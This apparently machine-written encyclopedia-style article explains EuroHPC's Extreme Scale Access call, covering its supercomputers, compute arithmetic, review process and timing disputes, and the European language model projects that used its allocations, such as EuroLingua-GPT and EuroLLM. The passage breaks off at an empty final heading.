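# EuroHPC Extreme Scale Access and the training of European large language models

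## What an Extreme Scale award gives, and on which machines

Extreme Scale Access is the call for proposals through which the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) awards its largest competitive allocations of supercomputer time. The EuroHPC JU is an EU body that buys supercomputers with European governments and allocates the EU's share of the computing time to researchers, companies and public authorities. Most Extreme Scale awards go to the physical sciences. A few have been used to train European large language models from scratch, which takes hundreds of thousands of hours on accelerator chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) that few universities or young companies own.

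The JU has 38 member countries besides the EU, including Norway, Switzerland, Israel and the United Kingdom. Schneider (2026), in *Faculty EuroHPC JU introduction*, puts its budget for 2021–2027 at around €7 billion: €3 billion from the EU's long-term budget, a similar sum from the participating countries, and €900 million from private members. According to EuroHPC JU (2025), it had awarded more than 145 million node hours to some 2,334 projects by December 2025. A node is one server in the machine, and a node hour is one hour's use of it.

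The JU can allocate only part of the time on each machine because it pays only part of the cost. Duczmal's *EuroHPC Infrastructure* reports that the EU contributed €283.9 million (50%) of the €567.8 million budget for buying exascale machines, and €53.6 million (35%) of the €153.1 million budget for mid-range machines and upgrades. The JU covers running costs at the same two rates. ENCCS (2021), Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, summarised the rules as giving the Union hours on a machine in direct proportion to its contribution. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* accordingly gives the JU's share as 35% on petascale systems (about 10^15 operations a second) and up to 50% on pre-exascale systems, which come closer to 10^18.

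The rest of the time belongs to the host country or to the group of countries that paid for the other half. LUMI, in Finland, has a consortium of eleven countries. *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers* (Maj and Ciżnicki, 2025) describes how Poland distributes its share through national calls. A team can therefore truthfully report a large award on LUMI without ever having applied to the JU.

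Any European organisation, including a company, may apply if it makes its results openly available. Winners pay nothing, but they must acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with dissemination events and file a final report. Cineca, which runs Leonardo, states in *EuroHPC Projects* that EuroHPC time is only for research and development. A company that wants to use the same chips for ordinary business must ask the hosting centre about its pay-per-use terms. An award also includes storage, and the EU-backed EPICURE project helps users tune their code for free, but winners need another funder for salaries and data collection.

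### The GPU partitions

The JU has procured twelve supercomputers so far, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*, and opens only the largest to this call. For 2026, the JU lists JUPITER, MareNostrum 5, Leonardo and LUMI. Each has several partitions, or groups of identical nodes. Some partitions contain only ordinary processors, which suit many simulations. People training language models use the GPU partitions, which have four accelerator modules per node on all four machines.

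| Partition | Location | Accelerator | Nodes | Peak per accelerator, 16-bit (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | NVIDIA GH200 | about 5,900 | 989 |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC | Barcelona, Spain | NVIDIA H100 | 1,120 | 989 |
| Leonardo Booster | Bologna, Italy | NVIDIA A100 | 3,456 | 312 |
| LUMI-G | Kajaani, Finland | AMD MI250X | 2,978 | 383 |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The peaks are the manufacturers' figures for the standard chips. Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 use custom versions, so their peaks are approximate.

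These speeds are much higher than the ones in press releases because they are for lower-precision arithmetic. Supercomputer rankings measure arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which simulations need. Schneider lists LUMI's 64-bit peak at 539 petaflops (10^15 FLOP per second), against 316 for Leonardo and 314 for MareNostrum 5. Language models train mostly on 16-bit numbers, which the same chips process many times faster. Multiplying out the table gives LUMI-G about 4.6 exaflops (10^18 FLOP per second), MareNostrum 5 ACC 4.4 and Leonardo Booster 4.3. The three older machines therefore have nearly equal capacity for training, despite LUMI's lead in the rankings. JUPITER Booster, at about 23 exaflops, has roughly five times the capacity of any of them.

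### From node hours to a trained model

EuroHPC publishes its awards in node hours, while AI developers talk about GPU hours or total FLOP. Three formulas connect them:

- GPU hours = node hours × GPUs per node
- FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation
- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It always falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data and for each other; 40% is respectable for a well-tuned run. In the third formula, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

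On MareNostrum 5 ACC, which has four H100 GPUs per node, 100,000 node hours equal 400,000 GPU hours, or 1.44 billion GPU seconds. That gives about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 989 trillion FLOP per second per GPU and 40% utilisation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so this is enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 9.5 trillion tokens, or one with 70 billion on about 1.4 trillion. These token counts are upper limits, since in a real project some hours also go to test runs, crashes and restarts.

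At equal utilisation, the same 100,000 node hours yield about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP on LUMI-G and 1.8 × 10^23 on Leonardo Booster. The Leonardo figure is less than a third of the Barcelona one. Two awards with equal node hours can therefore differ in compute by a factor of three, even when both are on GPU partitions.

Each AMD MI250X module in LUMI-G has two dies, and software treats each die as a separate GPU, so a node with four modules shows up as eight devices. A team using its own logs could report an award of 100,000 node hours as 800,000 GPU hours, while someone counting modules would report 400,000. Both counts give the same compute when multiplied by the matching peak speed, which is 383 trillion FLOP per second for a module and half that for a die. Multiplying die hours by the module's peak doubles the calculated compute.

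### Terms and size limits

The call has three tracks. The scientific track is open to proposals from academia and public research institutes. The industry track is for proposals whose principal investigator works in a company, and the public administration track is for those whose principal investigator works in the public sector. Meštrović (2023), in *EuroHPC JU Calls for Access & Peer-Review*, reported that 75% of the computing time was reserved for science, 20% for industry and 5% for public administration.

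An allocation lasts one year. The cut-off dates for 2026 proposals were 4 May and 19 October. At each cut-off, the JU sends the proposals received by then to evaluation, and access follows within six months. A team that applied by the May date could compute from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. According to Maj and Ciżnicki, a project may get one extension, of at most three months and 20% of the original hours, after a positive progress review. This is slow for AI work, because the team has to fix its plans and justify the hours almost a year and a half before the allocation ends.

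The limits on request size have changed, and older figures still circulate. Meštrović's 2023 talk listed a minimum for each partition: 775,000 node hours on LUMI-G, 420,000 on Leonardo Booster, and between 185,000 and 400,000 on the processor-only partitions. Each minimum was about a tenth of the hours on offer on that partition, so no partition could have had many more than ten winners. MareNostrum 5 ACC was not yet on the list. By autumn 2025, *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a talk from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gave a single range for the whole call, from 100,000 to 3,000,000 node hours.

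Maj and Ciżnicki give a third figure, more than 50 million core hours. This appears to be the 2023 minimum for LUMI, converted from node hours. On the processor partition, LUMI-C, the minimum was 390,000 node hours, or 49.9 million core hours at 128 cores per node. On LUMI-G it was 775,000 node hours, or 49.6 million core hours at 64 cores per node. The 2023 minimum on Leonardo Booster, with 32 cores per node, was only 13.4 million core hours. Core hours count ordinary processor cores, so they are almost useless for measuring GPU work. For 2026 the JU lists each system's resources in node hours, and applicants should use that list. The 2025 range indicates the order of magnitude.

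The lower minimum opens Extreme Scale Access to smaller language model training runs. The old LUMI-G threshold was equivalent to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, three times the worked example above, and a team that needed less had to apply elsewhere. A request for 100,000 node hours, at the lower end of the range, would occupy about eleven nodes for a year or the whole of MareNostrum 5 ACC for under four days. A request for 3,000,000 node hours, at the upper end, would take around three fifths of the JU's yearly time on that partition, so an award of that size is realistic only on larger partitions.

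EuroHPC JU's *Update on EuroHPC activities and MASP* (2025) reports 75 Extreme Scale awards from the cut-offs between December 2022 and April 2024, totalling 63.1 million node hours. The average award was about 840,000 node hours, though this figure combines GPU nodes with CPU-only ones. The 226 awards under Regular Access, the next call down in size, averaged about 132,000.

### Routes often confused with this one

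Projects can also get time on the same machines through several other routes, and announcements often say only that a project "won EuroHPC time". The table compares Extreme Scale Access with these routes and gives 2025 award sizes where a call specifies a range.

| Route | Who may apply | Size and length | Review time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Scale Access | Academia, industry, public bodies | 100,000–3,000,000 node hours; 1 year | Up to 6 months | Governing Board, from the experts' ranking |
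| Regular Access | Academia, industry, public bodies | From 20,000 node hours, with a cap per partition; 1 year | Up to 4 months | Governing Board, from the experts' ranking |
| AI Factory access: Large Scale | Companies | 50,000–2,400,000 GPU hours; 3, 6 or 12 months | About 2 weeks | Expert panel on industrial innovation |
| AI Factory access: AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node hours; 6 months | About 1 month | AI and technical experts |
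| Strategic access | Initiatives the Union considers strategic; no open call | A percentage of JU time, such as 5% for Destination Earth | No fixed period | Governing Board |
| Finnish LUMI Extreme Scale | Users of Finland's national share | Part of Finland's share of LUMI | One round planned for 2026 | Finland, through CSC |

Regular Access is the most similar access mode to Extreme Scale Access. It has the same three tracks, and EuroHPC JU (2025) describes a similar process, with a committee of scientists and engineers ranking the proposals. IT4Innovations lists an overall maximum of 1,800,000 node hours, but its limits for GPU partitions are much lower: 150,000 on LUMI-G, 220,000 on Leonardo Booster or JUPITER, and 100,000 on MareNostrum 5 ACC. The limit on MareNostrum 5 ACC, in Barcelona, is about the same as the minimum for Extreme Scale Access there.

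The AI Factories are centres that the JU has set up around its supercomputers to support AI users. Their Large Scale call is the easiest to misread because it is measured in GPU hours. At four GPUs per node, its range is 12,500 to 600,000 node hours, which overlaps heavily with Extreme Scale Access. A company with a proposal of that size can get an answer in two weeks instead of six months if it has already held a small trial allocation, so it would probably choose the slower call only if it needed more time than Large Scale allows.

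University groups do not have that option. Their fast route is AI for Science, which Maj and Ciżnicki describe as open to work on foundation models, including large language models. The JU may set aside up to 25% of its computing time for this route, according to the ADR Association (2025). Awards are limited to six months and 90,000 node hours. An academic team that wants to train a larger model has to use Regular or Extreme Scale Access, which takes longer.

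The Governing Board, on which the JU's members sit, grants strategic access free of charge and without a competitive call. The main example is Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital replica of the planet. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) gave it 5% of the JU's time on each of five machines for 2025–2026, half of the total the rules allow for strategic initiatives. The project applied on 1 October 2024 and received an answer on 27 November, after the Commission and the JU's Executive Director had assessed the request. Wood, in a talk at the European weather centre ECMWF, put Destination Earth's use in 2023–2025 at 4.2 million GPU node hours and 6.5 million CPU node hours.

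The EuroHPC call is easily confused with a Finnish one of the same name. CSC, the centre that hosts LUMI, runs its own "Extreme Scale" call for Finland's share of the machine, with a separate form and deadline. LUMI announced a single round for 2026, which closed on 26 February. Both calls offer time on LUMI-G, but the JU's reviewers do not see proposals to the Finnish call.

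## How proposals are judged

The JU ranks all Extreme Scale proposals from the same cut-off against each other, then awards hours in rank order until each machine has none left. A proposal can therefore pass every quality test and still receive no hours.

### What applicants have to show

Applicants fill in an online form and upload a Project Scope and Plan. As Meštrović described it in 2023, the form covers the principal investigator's CV and track record, the partition and hours requested, memory and storage needs, and plans for publicising the results. The main argument goes in the Scope and Plan, which explains why the project needs the hours, how well the software performs, how the team will manage its data, who will do the work and when they will reach each milestone. The principal investigator's employment contract must run for more than three months after the allocation ends, which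 excludes many researchers on short contracts.

The University of Stuttgart tells its researchers that an application needs a benchmark report with good results. The report shows how the software's speed changes as the team adds nodes. Sixteen times as many nodes would ideally do 16 times as much work per second, but chips spend more time exchanging data as their number grows. A training run that processes tokens 13 times as fast on 64 nodes as on 4 has a scaling efficiency of 81%. Guerreiro (2024), in *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls*, advised applicants to run these tests in good time on the machine they want to use. Teams with no computing time there can first apply for Benchmark Access, a small allocation that the JU decides on within about three weeks.

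A language model team also uses the tests to measure the utilisation on which it bases its request. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. On MareNostrum 5 ACC, that is about 126,000 node hours at 40% utilisation, but 169,000 at 30%. A team that overestimates its utilisation will use up its node hours before it has trained the model on all the data.

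IT4Innovations tells applicants to explain why they need Extreme Scale rather than Regular Access, whether their software is ready for it, and which scientific milestones justify the hours. It stresses that the application itself must include all of this, because external reviewers and most panel members rely on that document.

### From submission to access

Meštrović's 2023 talk set out these steps after submission:

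1. The JU makes an administrative check.
2. Technical reviewers and representatives of the computing centres assess whether the project is feasible on the machine.
3. External scientists review its excellence, innovation and impact.
4. The applicants respond to the reviews.
5. Rapporteurs, experts who each take charge of certain proposals, write reports for the committee.
6. The Access Resource Committee meets to grade and rank the proposals.
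7. The Resource Allocation Panel matches the ranking to the hours available on each system.
8. The Governing Board adopts the ranking list.
9. The JU tells the applicants the result, and the winners get access.

The response phase lets applicants correct a reviewer's misunderstanding before the committee meets. PRACE, the partnership that previously gave out time on Europe's largest machines, had a similar right to reply. Meštrović's chart for Regular Access has neither this phase nor the separate scientific evaluation before it, which is probably part of the reason Regular Access review takes four months and Extreme Scale review takes six.

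The committee has changed since 2023. Guerreiro's talk in November 2024 described setting up the committee as a task for 2024 and 2025, although Meštrović's chart already included a committee meeting. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* page now lists a chair, a vice-chair and seats for ten domains. Two members cover artificial intelligence, which had no category of its own in the JU's earlier award statistics. Both seats for the domain that includes linguistics are vacant. The committee now helps prepare calls, assign experts to proposals, set priorities and allocate time. It may have absorbed the Resource Allocation Panel, since IT4Innovations' 2025 summary of who evaluates proposals mentions the committee, scientific reviewers and technical experts but no separate panel.

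The application website is changing too. Applicants applied through PRACE's platform in 2023 and through a EuroHPC address by late 2024. The JU then sought a supplier for another platform. Its tender notice, *EuroHPC Peer-Review Platform* (2026), lists new requirements from generative AI and machine learning as one reason for developing the software further. The Governing Board's approval of a supplier appeared in the JU's online register, *Documents*, in November 2026.

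### Scores, ranking and reserves

Reviewers judge each proposal on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality and efficiency of its implementation. In the system Meštrović described, reviewers mark each criterion from 0 to 5. A proposal needs at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total, so scoring 3 on all three is not enough. The 2026 call uses the same three criteria.

Meštrović illustrated the ranking with an imaginary "System X", which has 80 million core hours available for five proposals requesting 200 million in total.

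| Rank | Total mark (out of 15) | Requested (million core hours) | Awarded | Left on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 14 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The third proposal meets the threshold but receives nothing because the two ranked above it have used all the available hours. To receive time, it would have needed a higher mark or less demand for the system. Meštrović gave the oversubscription as 60%, which is the 120 million excess hours divided by the 200 million requested. Applicants asked for 2.5 times the 80 million hours available.

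The shares reserved for the three tracks complicate this ranking. The 2026 call keeps the tracks, but the split of 75% for science, 20% for industry and 5% for public administration dates from 2023 and may no longer apply. Even in 2023, the JU could hardly have enforced the split on each partition separately. It offered 7.76 million node hours on LUMI-G, so the public administration share would have been about 388,000, half the minimum request of 775,000. The same was true on Leonardo Booster. The JU must have pooled the reserves across machines or treated them as rough targets.

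### Demand and awards

The first Extreme Scale cut-off, in December 2022, was heavily oversubscribed on the GPU partitions. Meštrović reported the results in core hours:

| Partition | Requested (million core hours) | Offered | Awarded | Requests as a multiple of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI-G | 1,753 | 689 | 689 | 2.5 |
| Leonardo Booster | 464 | 189 | 200 | 2.5 |
| LUMI-C (processors only) | 1,071 | 827 | 759 | 1.3 |

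Applicants asked for about 50 million node hours and received 23 million. On LUMI-G, they asked for 27.4 million and received 10.8 million. The JU awarded slightly more than it had offered on Leonardo Booster, but left 68 million core hours unawarded on LUMI-C, even though applicants had asked for more than it offered there. Perhaps the remaining LUMI-C proposals had failed the threshold or were too large for the hours left.

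Computational physics, which here means the study of the universe and of fundamental particles, received 56% of the awards. Chemistry and materials received 16%, engineering, mathematics and computer science together received another 16%, and Earth science received 12%. These percentages are consistent with a round of 25 awards, 14 of them in physics. Language models had no category of their own and would have fallen under computer science.

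In November 2024 Guerreiro reported 75 Extreme Scale awards totalling 63 million node hours, 189 Regular awards totalling 26 million, and 25 awards totalling 1 million under a call for AI and data-intensive applications. Extreme Scale therefore accounted for about a quarter of the projects and 70% of the hours. Physics had 29% of the projects in Guerreiro's breakdown by field, which appears to cover all three calls.

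Guerreiro also gave the number of submitted and successful projects for each country. These add up to 427 proposals and 289 awards, a success rate of 68%. Italy had the most awards, 73, followed by Spain with 31 and Germany with 28. The rate for Extreme Scale alone may well be lower, since the total includes calls with much smaller awards.

### The 2026 calendar and the published decisions

| | First round | Second round |
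|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, at 10:00 | 4 May 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Decision due | End of September 2026 | End of March 2027 |
| Allocation | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2028 |

These dates come from EuroHPC JU's call page. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* also gives 4 May for the first cut-off, but LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* gives 27 April. Proposals from the October round are now under review. Applicants in that round could attend a JU webinar on evaluation, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026) scheduled for 13 May, nine days after the first cut-off.

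The Governing Board approves the selected proposals in a formal decision after each cut-off. EuroHPC JU listed Decision 12/2025, on the fifth cut-off, in its register in early April 2025, about six months after that round closed, and Decision 25/2026, on the seventh, on 28 April 2026. Each entry contains only a title and a date, with no winners, marks or hours. The JU names successful projects on its separate page of awarded projects.

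The entries help show whether the JU keeps to its timetable. EuroHPC JU listed the decision for the eighth cut-off on 17 November 2026, six and a half months after the May deadline and seven weeks after the allocations should have begun. The winners may not have had to wait that long, because the JU posted several decisions on the same day and may have told applicants earlier.

### The dispute over review time

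The main complaint about this process comes from André Martins of the University of Lisbon and the translation company Unbabel. Martins helped develop EuroLLM, a family of language models that used an Extreme Scale award. In *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*, a talk at the EuroHPC Summit in March 2025, Martins (2025) called peer review "too slow" and argued that a six-month wait destroys the EU's competitiveness because AI moves so fast. Martins wanted the JU to identify projects that were delivering results and keep them supplied without interruption, for example through automatic renewal. Martins reported "no big pain points" overall, but also complained of hardware faults in large jobs, occasional long queues, and time limits that forced frequent restarts.

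In the official calendar, access starts about five months after the cut-off, a little less than Martins' figure. But a team that missed the May 2026 deadline by a day would have had to apply in October and could not have started until April 2027, almost eleven months later. Such a delay probably harms language model developers more than physicists. A simulation of colliding neutron stars is usually just as useful half a year later, whereas a language model planned in May could already be behind its open competitors when training starts.

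The JU has a faster way to review AI proposals. In the AI and data-intensive call that Guerreiro described, two experts reviewed each proposal, with no panel meeting or ranking. Every proposal above the threshold got a fixed amount of computing time, in order of arrival, until the hours ran out. The process took a month. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) keeps the one-month limit and the first-come, first-served rule. This process and the two-week review for companies answer Martins' complaint for industry and small academic projects, but not for university groups that need more computing time than AI for Science allows.

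Order of arrival would be a poor way to give out the largest awards. If the proposals for System X had arrived in reverse order of rank, the two weakest would still have failed, but the third-ranked proposal, which scored 10, would have taken 70 of the 80 million core hours. Neither of the two best would have fit into the remaining 10 million. A mistake also wastes more computing time at this scale, because the average Extreme Scale award up to 2024 was about twenty times as large as the average under the AI call.

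Ranking proposals requires only a common deadline and need not take six months. The JU ranks Regular Access proposals in four months. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026 for its public AI computing scheme, gives reviewers three to four weeks. Each applicant to that scheme agrees to review up to five competing applications, which saves the time needed to recruit outside experts but means applicants must judge their rivals. Extreme Scale Access could probably save a month or two and still keep outside reviewers and the applicants' response.

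Automatic renewal is harder to justify. It would spare successful teams a gap between awards but leave fewer hours for newcomers, and Martins was speaking for a team that already had an award. The 2026 call mentions continuation proposals. If these follow the usual cut-offs, a team that started in October 2026 would have to reapply in spring 2027, about halfway through its allocation, to avoid a break.

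## The language model projects that won time

Two language model projects, EuroLingua-GPT with one award and EuroLLM with two, have certainly won Extreme Scale time. There may be others, because the JU's award pages give the machine, the hours and the dates but often omit the call. The best evidence of the call is the project code that teams print in their acknowledgements, which begins with EHPC-EXT for Extreme Scale Access and EHPC-AIF for the AI Factory calls. The next best evidence is the team's own statement about which call it won.

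### EuroLingua-GPT

EuroLingua-GPT was a joint project of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* lists an award of 2.2 million node hours on the MareNostrum 5 ACC partition, from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2025. Fraunhofer IAIS's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024) gives the same amount in GPU hours and states that the award came through Extreme Scale Access. It was about 45% of the JU's yearly time on that partition, enough to run 1,000 H100s for a year.

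ENCCS's *AI Sweden and Fraunhofer to develop European Language Models* (2024) puts the award at 430,000 GPU node hours, a fifth of the official number. The JU and both partners agree on the larger amount, so the ENCCS figure is almost certainly a mistake. It is close to the 420,000 node hours that EuroLLM received on the same machine, and ENCCS may have confused the two awards.

The main goal was a 180-billion-parameter model covering the 24 official EU languages and several programming languages. The partners also planned to study how data quality affects multilingual models, and to work out scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with its size and, in this case, the number of languages. Fraunhofer IAIS also announced smaller models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and expected to publish the first within months. The award was large enough for all this, since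 8.8 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation could train a 180-billion-parameter model on more than 11 trillion tokens.

Neither the 180-billion-parameter model nor any smaller model under the EuroLingua name ever appeared, and the partners do not seem to have publicly explained why. In April 2026, a year after the allocation ended, AI Sweden's *EuroLingua-GPT* still listed the models as expected outcomes.

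The project did promise a software framework for training language models, called Modalities, which now exists. *Modalities, a PyTorch-native Framework For Large-scale LLM Training and Research* (Lübbering, Ruland and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reduces communication delays on large machines. When 1,024 GPUs share an 8-billion-parameter model, each message between them shrinks to about 0.4 megabytes, and the delay in starting each message then limits speed more than the network's capacity does. Modalities bundles parts of the model into larger messages, which uses slightly more memory. The tests ran on Leonardo, though, and the paper names no EuroLingua model.

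*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), a study of how to select training text, may be another product of the project. It acknowledges EuroHPC for time on MareNostrum 5 and matches the project's plan to study data quality, but does not mention EuroLingua. The researchers had three language models score web pages for educational value, then trained small classifiers to imitate those scores with less computation in 35 languages. They kept a page only if all three classifiers ranked it highly enough. Test models with 2 billion parameters did 4.3% better on average when trained on this text than on pages selected by simple rules, even though the classifiers kept 4.8% more text. A stricter threshold raised the gain to 6.7% but kept 15.8% less text.

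Two finished models could easily pass for EuroLingua models:

- **Teuken-7B** comes from OpenGPT-X, a German project that Fraunhofer leads. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6* states that the team trained it on 6 trillion tokens on JUWELS Booster, a German machine in Jülich. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks* mentions MareNostrum only as a way to continue the training later.
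- **The TrustLLM model** comes from an EU project in which both EuroLingua partners took part. According to CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*, an entry in the EU's database of research results, it has 7.8 billion parameters and saw 2.3 trillion tokens. The entry does not name the machine. Even if the whole run took place on EuroLingua's allocation, it would have needed only about 76,000 H100 hours at 40% utilisation, less than 1% of the award.

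There seems to be no public account of how many of the 8.8 million hours the partners used.

### EuroLLM

EuroLLM received less than a fifth as much time as EuroLingua-GPT and released models in three sizes. Its members include the University of Lisbon's Instituto Superior Técnico, the University of Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay and Unbabel. The Lisbon group and Unbabel had built Tower, a family of translation models, by further training existing language models. With EuroLLM they wanted to train a model from scratch.

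André Martins put the EuroLLM award at 1.68 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5. *EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gives the award's code as EHPC-EXT-2023E01-042, which confirms that it came through Extreme Scale Access. The paper also acknowledges two EuroHPC awards whose codes begin with EHPC-AI, apparently from the older call for AI and data-intensive applications. The Extreme Scale hours therefore did not cover all of the project's computing.

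All three models support the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. *EuroLLM* (2024) describes the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The team used it to decide each language's share of the training data and to build the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that the larger models also use.

The 9-billion-parameter model followed. In *EuroLLM-9B*, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) also released EuroFilter, a classifier that rates the educational quality of web pages in many languages. The 1.7B and 9B models together had more than 300,000 downloads by March 2025.

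The largest model, EuroLLM-22B, has 22.6 billion parameters. Slator's *Europe’s Large Multilingual Vision-Language Models Hit the Stage* reported a preview version trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the University of Edinburgh announced the final version on 16 December 2025. According to utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B* on Hugging Face, the training run used about 4 trillion tokens and 400 H100 GPUs on MareNostrum 5, which is 100 nodes, or 9% of the partition. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 41 days without interruptions and use 390,000 GPU hours, less than a quarter of the award.

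The team sorted its multilingual web pages into three tiers by quality and saved the best for last. It also changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text alters the model:

| Phase | Tokens | Learning rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | Rises to its peak, then stays constant | Mostly web pages, with translated sentence pairs, Wikipedia, books, mathematics and code |
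| 2 | 400 billion | Falls to a tenth of the peak | Less web text, more multilingual text, stricter quality filters |
| 3 | 100 billion | Falls to zero | The best web pages, synthetic mathematics, and extra books and code |

Training on books and code in the final phase increased the length of input the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, which matters for tasks like translating whole documents.

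The hardware faults that André Martins complained of in 2025 affected communication between nodes. After each batch, the GPUs must combine their corrections to the model before any of them can continue, so one faulty network link can hold up all 100 nodes. Each restart forced by the job time limits also delays training, because a team has to reload its last saved copy of the model and may have to queue for nodes first. Martins advised EuroHPC to keep its supercomputers for training and leave inference, which means running finished models for users, to cloud companies.

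#### How good the 22B model is

Ramos and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned version, which the team had trained further to follow requests, with several other open models. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, has three times as many parameters, and its developers also published its training data. Gemma 3 is from Google, and Qwen 3 is from the Chinese company Alibaba. Higher scores are better.

| Test | EuroLLM-22B | Apertus-70B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3-32B |
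|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, English (MMLU-Pro) | 50.8 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 74.1 |
| Mathematics, English (MATH-500) | 54.5 | 42.3 | 88.5 | 85.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 53.9 | 44.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Knowledge, EU languages (MMLU-ProX) | 46.8 | 37.8 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| School mathematics, EU languages (MGSM) | 77.8 | 73.6 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| Common sense, EU languages (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
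| Translation (FLORES) | 88.9 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Translation (WMT24++) | 83.9 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Translation (WMT25) | 80.9 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 75.9 |

EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus-70B on 14 of the 18 English and EU-language tests. Some of this lead comes from better fine-tuning rather than from pretraining on MareNostrum 5. The preview version, fine-tuned with an older recipe, beat Apertus-70B on six of the ten English tests, while the final version beat it on eight. Before fine-tuning, Apertus-70B was the stronger model. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to its greater size and its 15 trillion training tokens, almost four times as many as EuroLLM's.

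In its announcement, the University of Edinburgh called the model competitive with or better than global models of similar size on multilingual tasks. The team's results support this only for translation, where EuroLLM-22B beat Qwen on all three tests and roughly tied with Gemma on two. On the other EU-language tests, Gemma and Qwen led by 7 to 25 points. The gap is probably wider in practice, because the team ran every model without the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen 3 can do before it answers. Gemma and Qwen had been available since spring 2025, more than half a year before EuroLLM-22B came out.

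EuroLLM's other Extreme Scale award is for JUPITER. The University of Edinburgh described it as a grant of 2 million GPU hours starting in 2026, which the team will use to extend its models to speech, images and video. The team had already released EuroVLM, which handles images and text. In August 2026 the EuroLLM website still presented the 22B text model as the project's flagship.

### Large awards by other routes

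The JUPITER grant is the only language model award starting in 2025 or 2026 that a team's own statement clearly ties to Extreme Scale Access. Two other awards from that period are large enough for Extreme Scale Access, but whether they were made under it is unconfirmed. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* lists 600,000 node hours on Leonardo Booster for a 27-billion-parameter model, over three months from August 2025. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* lists 800,000 node hours on LUMI-G for a 32-billion-parameter model, over three months from November 2025. Both projects planned federated training, in which separate computers train copies of a model and periodically merge their results.

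The three-month terms suggest that the awards came from the AI Factory Large Scale call, since Extreme Scale allocations last a year. The Leonardo award of 2.4 million GPU hours equals that call's maximum. The LUMI award of 3.2 million exceeds it, so it may have come some other way.

#### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres that plans to build open models for all the official EU languages. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it. In May 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had won 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI for one year through Finland's national Extreme Scale call. The consortium wanted the time for experiments with small models, to find out how best to filter and mix training data before building large ones.

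In July 2025, OpenEuroLLM described 38 reference models that let researchers compare results language by language. Each has 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had also trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. Its larger efforts are a 9-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter training run.

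OpenEuroLLM received its main allocation through strategic access. On 12 December 2025 the consortium announced an allocation of more than 10 million GPU hours across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, and said it was the first AI project to receive such access at several EuroHPC centres. This is more than EuroLingua-GPT received, although the totals are not directly comparable because the chips differ.

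#### MultiSynt

MultiSynt produces training data for both EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM. Most European languages have far less text online than English, so the project uses language models to translate and rewrite existing documents. EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt* lists 500,000 node hours on MareNostrum 5 for a year from December 2025 and names Maximilian Idahl of the German company ellamind as principal investigator. It also reports that the team generated trillions of tokens in an earlier six-month allocation. A model trained on this text could match a baseline model with 75% less compute.

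MultiSynt's own award was for AI Factory access, and was not one of the "parallel Extreme Scale proposals" for training large models mentioned on the award page. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents more than a trillion tokens of text translated across 36 languages, lists AI Factory codes for both Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 in its acknowledgements.

#### The Large AI Grand Challenge

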